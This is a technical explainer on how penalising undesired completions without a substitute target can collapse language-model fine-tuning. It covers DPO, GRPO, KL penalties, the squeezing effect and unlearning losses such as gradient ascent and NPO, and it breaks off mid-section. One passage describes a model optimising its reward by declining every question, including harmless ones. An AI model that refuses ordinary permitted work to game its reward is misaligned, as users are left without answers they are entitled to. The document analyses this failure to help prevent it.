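# Penalising bad responses without a replacement: how negative rewards can collapse language-model fine-tuning, and how to prevent it

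## What the training signals are and what "collapse" means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already write fluent text. Developers use it to change how the model responds, for example to make it follow instructions, to correct false answers, or to stop abusive ones. Part of this work is penalising a set of undesired completions, meaning responses that training should make less likely.

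A model's probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so lowering the probability of an undesired completion raises the probability of other responses. A penalty alone does not determine which ones. Developers can add a substitute target, which is a response (or a distribution over responses) that training makes more likely instead. Negative-only training lowers the probability of undesired completions without a substitute target. The freed probability may go to a better answer, but it may also go to a different bad answer, gibberish, or one cautious phrase that the model then gives everyone. "Collapse" refers to any of these bad outcomes.

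### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

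Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

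where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose the response "Sydney." consists of two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The response then has probability 0.54 and log-probability of about −0.62. All the losses below push such sums up or down.

### Three signals on one prompt

The most direct way to fix the Australian answer is to show the model a correct one. Supervised fine-tuning takes a given response $y^+$, here "Canberra.", and minimises

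$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

This loss has no term for "Sydney", and imitation can even make an unwanted answer more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small open model on only the chosen responses from a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose too, because the model had learned the dataset's register, which good and bad responses share.

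A preference signal uses both answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, here "Canberra." and "Sydney.". It also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from just before this stage of training. Call $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the log-ratio of a response. For one pair the loss is

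$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, 0.1 by default in the paper's experiments. The two log-ratios measure how far each response's log-probability has moved from its starting value. The gradient raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with a common weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the first log-ratio rises above the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is below 0.05 once the gap between them reaches 30. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can improve while "Canberra." becomes less likely, provided that the log-probability of "Sydney." falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement, and a later section covers it.

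The third signal is a number. The model samples a response, a grader scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward and $b(x)$ a baseline, for example the average reward on that prompt. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over responses that the policy samples. Training moves $\theta$ a small step along this gradient. The difference $A = R - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

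The baseline makes the updates less noisy and, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It contributes $b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which equals $b(x) \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. With an average-reward baseline, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 produces the same advantages as scoring them 0 and −1. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update lowers a response's probability, so a reward of zero can also penalise a response.

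*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO and the common reinforcement-learning methods as sums of a part that raises the probability of selected responses and a part that lowers the probability of others. Most penalties in current practice are therefore combined with some positive signal. How well the positive part protects against collapse depends on the method.

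### Group advantages and the KL penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight samples on the Australian question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65, a much heavier penalty for the same mistake. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no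 training signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, plain GRPO therefore penalises a failure only when it also reinforces a success in the same group. But every token in a response receives the same advantage, as Lambert notes, so GRPO penalises the sound steps of a failed attempt along with the faulty one.

The KL penalty addresses a different worry, which is that the policy drifts away from sensible language while it chases reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted it from the reward $r$:

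$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta(y),$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. A response that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model now lowers the objective, and $\beta$ controls by how much. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose "Sydney." gets a reward of −1, every other response gets 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference model answered "Sydney." 60% of the time, the optimal policy does so about 17% of the time, and every other response becomes about twice as likely, whether it is right ("Canberra.") or wrong ("Melbourne."). So a pure penalty combined with a KL penalty does have a substitute target, which is the rest of the reference distribution in its old proportions.

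A model can stay fluent and still write bad text. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to them, this would usually produce incoherent output, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training optimised for negative sentiment while keeping the model close to natural language. The model soon answered every prompt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text, because the human raters had been told to score such text very low. Lambert reports that many developers now turn the KL penalty off entirely in reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a given training run may not include one.

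### Why pushing down differs from pushing up

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, but it can fall without limit. When training raises the probability of "Canberra.", the supervised loss reaches zero at probability 1 and the updates stop. From a probability of 0.5, a response's log-probability can rise by only 0.69, but it falls by 13 if the probability drops to one in a million, and by another 14 if it drops to one in a trillion. A user could not notice the second drop, yet it reduces a loss of the form $+\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ slightly more than the first does. The gradient on the penalised token's logit also doesn't fade as the probability falls, because it is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

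The other half of the asymmetry is that ruling out a response gives less information than specifying the right one. "Say Canberra" specifies one response, while "not Sydney" excludes one and leaves all the others. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Wang and colleagues describe both halves when they write that the standard negative objective "is unbounded below and specifies no learning target".

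Several methods slow the push against bad responses. DPO does this through its shrinking weight. GRPO cuts off the gradient for a penalised token once its probability has dropped by a set fraction within one batch, but the comparison starts afresh with the next batch, so the probability falls more slowly but can still fall just as far. In on-policy training, which uses responses sampled from the current policy, the penalty fades out because a response that the policy has almost stopped producing is rarely sampled. Off-policy training on a fixed file of bad examples lacks this safeguard because it penalises the same "Sydney." again on every pass through the data.

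Explicit penalties in text generation go back at least to 2019. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, lowered the log-probability of malicious and overused replies, and found in preliminary experiments that they had to add ordinary likelihood training for the model to keep its original performance. Later that year Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, gave the approach the name it still has, unlikelihood training. To stop models from repeating themselves, they added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on tokens that had already appeared, where $p$ is the token's probability, to the usual likelihood term on the true next token. This penalty cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when $p$ is zero.

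### Three kinds of collapse

Three failures go by the name of collapse. They have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One form of collapse is incoherent output. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model might write "capital the when Australia when when when". Rafailov and colleagues saw something similar in a baseline for DPO that raised the log-probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's weighting. (They called this "unlikelihood", but they minimised $\log p$ itself, not the bounded penalty of Welleck and colleagues.) On a summarisation task, the model filled its answers with the word "when", even though it was also trained on preferred responses. They blamed the unconstrained lowering of log-probability. Gibberish can also appear without a penalty on bad responses. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment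 and left out the KL penalty, they got phrases such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In both cases, nothing in the optimisation kept the model close to ordinary language. The remedies are a bounded loss, a KL penalty or continued likelihood training.

When a model loses good responses, by contrast, its text stays fluent. Before training, the model answered "Canberra." a quarter of the time when asked for Australia's capital. After the penalty on "Sydney." it says "Melbourne.", and when someone asks which city has the famous opera house, it says "Perth." instead of "Sydney." Good and bad responses share tokens and internal features, so a penalty on the bad ones also affects the good ones. He and Glass found this with single words. Penalising insults sometimes also made the frequent words in them less probable in normal text. They exempted the most common words, so that in "i hate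 you" only "hate" was penalised. The general remedies are to target the penalty more narrowly and to add a separate training term that keeps good responses probable.

The last kind is a universal non-answer, where the model replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to everything, including the question about Australia, a request for a pancake recipe and seven times eight. The optimiser may be working as designed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and declining earns 0. A model that is right on 40% of questions averages −0.2 if it always answers and 0 if it always declines. If it cannot tell which questions it will get right, declining everything is its best policy. The text is grammatical and the average reward rises, so a monitor that looks for gibberish or falling reward will not detect the problem. A KL penalty may slow this, but the remedy is to change the rewards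 so that declining everything is no longer the best policy.

This last failure can also occur without penalties, and penalties can reduce it. He and Glass started from dialogue models trained only with the ordinary likelihood objective. The models' most frequent reply, something like "I don't know", made up around 30% of their responses. Negative training, alongside ordinary training, reduced that share and made the replies more varied.

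## Calculate where the probability goes when a response is penalised

The simplest calculation treats each possible reply to a prompt as a single option with its own logit. Write $z_j$ for the logit of reply $j$, $p_j$ for its probability, and $b$ for the reply that training penalises. Negative-only training minimises $\log p_b$. Under the softmax, $\log p_b = z_b - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the derivative of this loss is $1 - p_b$ with respect to $z_b$ and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, and one step of size $\eta$ gives

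$$z_b \to z_b - \eta(1 - p_b), \qquad z_j \to z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq b).$$

The penalised reply's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_b)$. Every other reply's logit rises by $\eta$ times that reply's probability, so the logits of replies that were already likely rise the most.

### A bad reply that was already rare

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives the stock reply "I'm not sure." with probability 0.80, the good reply "Canberra." with 0.10, the bad reply "Sydney." with 0.05, and gibberish with 0.05. Penalising "Sydney." once, with $\eta = 1$, lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the logits of the stock reply, "Canberra." and the gibberish by 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit's change, then divided by the sum of these products, 1.963. The stock reply rises to 0.907, while "Canberra." falls to 0.056,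 "Sydney." to 0.010 and the gibberish to 0.027.

"Canberra." has lost nearly half its probability, although nothing penalised it. Its logit rose, but the stock reply's logit rose much more, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The stock reply's probability rose by 0.107, of which only 0.040 came from "Sydney." and the rest from "Canberra." and the gibberish.

The optimal policy under a pure penalty combined with a KL penalty keeps the other replies in their old proportions. With "Sydney." at 0.010, "Canberra." would then have a probability of 0.104. A gradient step on the penalty without the KL term does not preserve those proportions, so the result here is quite different.

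The step size isn't to blame. For a small step, the log-probability of any other reply $j$ changes by about $\eta(p_j - c)$, where

$$c = \sum_k p_k^2 - p_b.$$

Replies with a probability above $c$ gain probability, and those below it lose probability. Here $c$ is 0.605, and only the stock reply is above it. At $\eta = 1$ the exact cutoff is 0.674. A lower learning rate slows the transfer, but the same reply still gains.

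### A bad reply that the model usually gives

Now let "Sydney." start at 0.80, with "Canberra." at 0.10 and two other replies at 0.05 each. The sum of squares is unchanged, but subtracting 0.80 makes $c$ negative, so every other reply gains probability. After one step with $\eta = 1$, "Sydney." falls to about 0.752, "Canberra." rises to about 0.127, and the other two rise to about 0.060 each.

The same penalty therefore makes the good reply more likely when the model tends to make the mistake, and less likely when the model rarely writes the bad example and another reply dominates. Someone with a file of undesired completions can check this before training by computing how likely the current model is to produce each one. Even in the favourable case, "Canberra." gains the most only because it is the model's second choice. If the second choice had been "Melbourne.", that reply would have gained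 the most.

### Adding a supervised step on the good reply

A supervised step on "Canberra." moves the logits in the opposite directions, raising the logit of "Canberra." by $\eta$ times one minus its probability and lowering every other logit by $\eta$ times that response's own probability. If this step is added to the penalty on "Sydney." with equal weight, the terms that depend on probability cancel. The logit of "Canberra." then rises by exactly $\eta$, the logit of "Sydney." falls by exactly $\eta$, and the other two don't change. One step with $\eta = 1$, starting from the distribution in which "Sydney." was rare, gives the following.

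| Reply | Start | Penalty only | Supervised step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 0.80 | 0.907 | 0.513 | 0.702 |
| Good ("Canberra.") | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.351 | 0.238 |
| Bad ("Sydney.") | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| Gibberish | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.044 |

The supervised step alone raises the probability of "Canberra." the most, but it also makes "Sydney." more likely, because the stock reply's logit drops so far that every other reply gains probability relative to it. The combined step raises the probability of "Canberra." to about 0.238 and still cuts that of "Sydney." by two thirds.

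The exact cancellation depends on the logits being independent. A network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so a change meant for one reply also moves others, by amounts that depend on how similar the network's internal representations are. When replies have several tokens, both terms act on the same distribution only up to the first token where the replies differ. After that, the model is predicting from different text. Ren and Sutherland (2024) likewise say in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the upward pressure cancels the downward pressure when the preceding text is identical, but they expect the penalty's side effects to dominate when it is not.

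### Why a fixed file keeps pushing

The push on the penalised logit, $\eta(1-p_b)$, does not shrink as the reply becomes less likely, and training on a fixed set of bad examples applies it again on every pass through the data.

After three penalty steps in the case where "Sydney." started at 0.05, the probability of "Sydney." is about 0.0002, the stock reply is at 0.985, and "Canberra." is at 0.010, a tenth of its original probability. The first step had already reduced "Sydney." to 1%, so the last two removed only one percentage point from it, but they removed more than four from "Canberra.".

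Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found the same constant push while studying unlearning, the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a finished model. In a linear softmax classifier, the gradient for an example that the model has "forgotten" stays about as large as the input vector, so the parameters can drift by a constant amount at every step. When they used the bare penalty to make a language model forget biographies of invented authors, its performance on other tasks soon fell to zero and its outputs became gibberish, which they attribute to this drift. Their own loss reduces the weight on an example as its probability falls.

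The four-reply calculation doesn't explain the gibberish, because repeated penalties there would leave the model always giving one fluent stock reply. The calculation uses independent logits, which confine the damage to a single prompt, but when parameters are shared, an update that never shrinks can also disturb predictions in contexts unrelated to the bad examples.

In on-policy training the model samples the bad reply with probability $p_b$, so the expected drop in its logit is $\eta\, p_b(1-p_b)$. At a probability of 0.05 this is 0.0475 instead of 0.95, and at one in a million it is about a millionth. The expected changes to the other logits shrink by the same factor. Applying the expected step to the original distribution lowers "Sydney." from 0.05 to 0.046 and "Canberra." from 0.10 to 0.097. The good reply still loses probability, but much less of it, and the drop shrinks as the bad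 reply becomes rarer.

On-policy sampling reduces the problem but does not remove it, because individual updates can be large even when their average is small. When the policy samples a rare reply, the penalty on that sample has its full size, and a long response that is typical overall can still contain a few improbable tokens. *SPS* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, penalising a token of negligible probability barely affects that token but concentrates probability on the token that already dominates, which makes the model's outputs less varied. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for each token that is meant to identify the harmful ones before the update.

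### The squeezing effect in experiments

Ren and Sutherland call this redistribution the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier on fixed features, they prove that a step penalising one class always lowers that class's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other class. The effect on the remaining classes depends on the starting distribution. They all gain equally if it is flat, but all lose if one class holds nearly all the probability. The rarer the penalised class is, the more probability the remaining classes tend to lose. In these calculations, $\eta$ is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, not the learning rate alone.

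They illustrated this with a classifier of 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, penalising one spread the freed probability evenly over the others. They then used a peaked distribution that favoured classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and hardly changed the rest. From the same starting distribution, penalising class 42, whose probability was roughly one in 100,000, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10, which had been fairly likely. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

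Ren and Sutherland trained open language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words throughout training. During DPO on fixed pairs, almost all of these became less likely, including the preferred responses.

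To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland took the token the model rated most likely at each position in each preferred response, given the preceding text, and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred responses themselves had risen more slowly even under supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. A model that puts this much probability on its top-rated tokens may still write bad answers, because those tokens reflect whatever tendencies it already had. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability is one reason models start to repeat phrases.

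Two further results fit the explanation. More supervised fine-tuning beforehand, which makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses rarer, led to a faster decline during DPO. The decline slowed when supervised fine-tuning used both the preferred and the rejected responses, because the usual DPO penalty then fell on responses the model was more likely to produce.

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO, winning about 47% of comparisons against the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The test is suggestive, but it does not isolate squeezing, because the extra fine-tuning also trained the model on more text and, as Ren and Sutherland point out, many rejected responses are reasonable answers in their own right. The test also used only one model, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the two automated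 judges gave quite different estimates of the gain (after two passes, the win rate was only 52% according to Claude).

Later papers mostly accept this mechanism but differ on where to intervene. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar redistribution in multiclass logistic regression, so the effect does not depend on DPO or on language. It proposes weakening the push against a rejected response only once that response has become very unlikely, because many rejected responses still carry useful information. This fits the arithmetic above, where penalising a common mistake did not lower the probability of the good reply.

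For models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives". The loss on a pair with an easy negative is already small, but DPO's weighting often does not shrink enough to suppress the gradient from the rejected response.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the residual, the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the training label, over many successive updates. Under negative updates, the residual grows fastest in the directions where the loss surface curves most steeply, and the paper identifies this growth as the source of squeezing. The paper also uses "squeezing effect" as another name for likelihood displacement, but the two are worth distinguishing because squeezing describes where the probability goes and can happen under a loss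 that contains no preferred response.

### Whether a single-step effect lasts

Wang and colleagues accept that one negative update shifts probability towards whatever is currently most probable under the model. But they object to explaining a whole training run this way when the loss also contains a positive part, because the positive part keeps changing what is most probable.

The four-reply example shows the difficulty. If we start again with "Sydney." at 0.05 and repeat the combined step, which penalises "Sydney." and reinforces "Canberra.", then after three steps with $\eta = 1$ "Canberra." has probability 0.70 and the stock reply has 0.28. Because "Canberra." is now the most likely reply, penalising "Sydney." raises the probability of "Canberra.", whereas the same penalty lowered it at the start of the run.

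Ren and Sutherland's measurements of log-probabilities during training cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because they reflect both parts of the loss. The rise from −113 to −63 over a full DPO run could be partly due to the push on preferred responses. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between the two pressures to future work.

Wang and colleagues separate the parts with a method they call endpoint probing. They first train a model to the end and have it answer a set of held-out prompts $x'$. These final answers, $y_{\text{end}}$, are the endpoints, and they stand in for whatever target the training was implicitly heading towards. The endpoint loss measures how unlikely a model with parameters $\theta$ finds them:

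$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}} \mid x'),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the prompts. They then return to the checkpoints saved along the way. At checkpoint $\theta^{(t)}$, they ask how much one gradient step on a training loss $\mathcal{L}$ would reduce the endpoint loss:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta^{(t)}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\big(\theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})\big).$$

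For a small step, $\Delta$ is approximately $\eta$ times the inner product of two gradients, and this inner product is the endpoint-probing score:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}; \theta^{(t)}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta^{(t)})^\top\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The score is positive when the step moves the model towards its eventual answers and negative when it moves the model away. Because gradients add, the score of a combined loss is the sum of the scores of its positive and negative parts, so each part can be measured at the same checkpoint.

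In the four-reply example, let the endpoint be "Canberra." and the parameters be the logits. At the start, the penalty on "Sydney." scores −0.505 and the supervised term scores +1.455, for a total of +0.950. The combined update therefore moves toward "Canberra.", although the penalty alone would move away from it. After three combined steps, the penalty's score is +0.13.

Wang and colleagues checked the approximation for DPO and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO derives. They applied a real gradient step to a copy of the model and compared $\Delta$ with $\delta$. The squared correlation was close to 1 across checkpoints. In one DPO run, they also replaced the model's most likely final answers with randomly sampled ones, and the signs of the scores stayed the same.

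The score measures each step against the answers the model gives at the end of the run, so a step towards bad final answers still gets a positive score. A negative score doesn't establish harm either, because a component that holds the model back from its final answers may be restraining it usefully. A score near zero can mean that the gradients are weak or that they are strong but nearly perpendicular, so Wang and colleagues also report the length of each gradient and the angle between them.

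Also, the formula describes a plain gradient step, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. The actual update therefore may not point exactly in the direction the score assumes, and it does not split as neatly into a positive and a negative part.

Within these limits, the method can test whether squeezing persists, and the result depended on the loss. The negative part kept pointing towards the endpoints under a negative-only loss. Under DPO, it did so only late in training and only on some prompts, and under GRPO it consistently pointed away from them.

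## Choose a loss when only bad examples are available

Sometimes a developer has examples of undesired completions but no replacements for them. The best-studied version of this problem is machine unlearning, where the undesired completions come from the training data and may contain private details or copyrighted text. The data to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. An unlearned model is judged by how closely it matches the retrained model, which the same training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model with a short round of fine-tuning.

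### How TOFU measures forgetting

Many comparisons use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains profiles of 200 invented authors, each made up of 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. These tasks are called forget01, forget05 and forget10, after the percentage of the data to be forgotten. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them before fine-tuning, which makes it practical to produce the retrained model for comparison.

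Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark's two measures, which both use a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 also wrote a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ with the same sentence template. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

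where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The ratio is small when the model knows the answer and grows as the wrong answers become equally plausible.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios on the forget set could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model can fail by forgetting too little or too much, since either makes it differ from the retrained model. The test is easier to pass on forget01 because, with only 40 questions, it can detect only large differences.

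Model utility measures what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, made up of three scores on each of three topics. The scores are the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and a truth-ratio score. The topics are retained invented authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its components is, so the model must do reasonably well on all nine to get a high score.

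### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Early unlearning methods ran training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on each example, so raising that loss on the forget set should roughly undo what the model learned there. This is gradient ascent, and it amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

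where $D_F$ is the forget set. It is the bare penalty of the four-reply calculation, applied to a whole file.

Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They made ten passes over the forget set and used five random seeds per task. On forget01, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. On forget05 and forget10, it never reached 0.05 and soon fell far below that. In the same runs, utility collapsed and the outputs became the gibberish described earlier.

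Forget quality probably rises briefly because it measures how closely the model matches the retrained model. As training lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, the model comes close to the retrained model and then moves away from it. A developer could try to stop training at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when the peak came.

They attribute the collapse to the drift that the penalty's constant push causes. For two-class logistic regression, they prove that the logits of the forgotten examples move away from their initial values in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so that the examples hardly affect one another. Prompts to a language model share words and structure, so the theorem explains why the push continues but doesn't predict how much it damages responses to other prompts.

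*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, after applying gradient ascent on forget10. When asked what an invented author's parents did for a living, the model repeated "always" over and over. All three of the paper's automatic measures scored this answer at zero, which counts as perfect forgetting.

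### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. If we delete $\Delta(y_w)$ from the DPO loss and rescale, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta(y))\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

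The ratio $r$ compares the completion's current probability with its probability under the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient of the bare penalty multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2 r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

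The weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as the completion becomes less likely than under the reference model. The rate depends on $\beta$.

| Probability relative to the reference model | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | about 0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

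As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 at every ratio and NPO becomes gradient ascent, so a very low $\beta$ gives little protection against collapse.

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because the ratio applies to the whole completion. A 50-token answer reaches that ratio when the probability of a typical token has fallen to 63% of its old value. The same change per token in a five-token answer lowers the ratio only to 1/10, where the weight at $\beta = 0.1$ is still 0.89. NPO's weight therefore falls much sooner on long completions than on short ones.

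The shrinking weight also slows the drift over time. Let $s$ be the amount by which a completion's log-probability has fallen, so that $r = e^{-s}$. If each step of gradient ascent adds roughly a constant $c$ to $s$, then $s$ is about $ct$ after $t$ steps. Under NPO each step adds $cW$, which is about $2c\,e^{-\beta s}$ once $s$ is large, so $s$ grows only like $\frac{1}{\beta}\log t$. Zhang and colleagues prove this logarithmic rate in the same logistic-regression setting. Lowering the log-probability by another 10 then multiplies the total number of steps by about 22,000 if $\beta = 1$, but by only 2.7 if $\beta = 0.1$. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, the drift still continues indefinitely under NPO.

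For a single completion, NPO also moves probability to the same completions as the bare penalty, because the weight changes only the size of each step. In the earlier example, "Sydney." starts at 0.05, "Canberra." at 0.10 and a stock reply at 0.80. After three NPO steps with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, "Sydney." is at 0.004, "Canberra." at 0.037 and the stock reply at 0.94. NPO does less damage than the bare penalty, which left "Canberra." at 0.010, but "Canberra." still loses more than half of its probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would still be above 0.8 at the third step, so the outcome would be close to the bare penalty's.

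NPO gives every completion a weight of 1 at the start, including those that the model almost never writes. SimNPO, a successor that drops the reference model, behaves differently. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin that developers often set to zero. With $\gamma = 0$, differentiating gives a weight of $\frac{2}{|y|} \cdot \frac{\bar p^\beta}{1 + \bar p^\beta}$, where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the completion's token probabilities. For a one-token reply and $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.89 if the model gives the reply 80% of the time, but 0.095 if it does so 5% of the time. SimNPO therefore starts with a weak push on rare completions, which is where the four-reply calculation found that a penalty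 hurts the good reply. The price is that nothing in the loss measures how far the model has moved from where it began.

### Adding a loss on retained data

Most unlearning runs also train on examples that the model should keep. The retain loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the retain set $D_R$, added with a weight $\lambda$:

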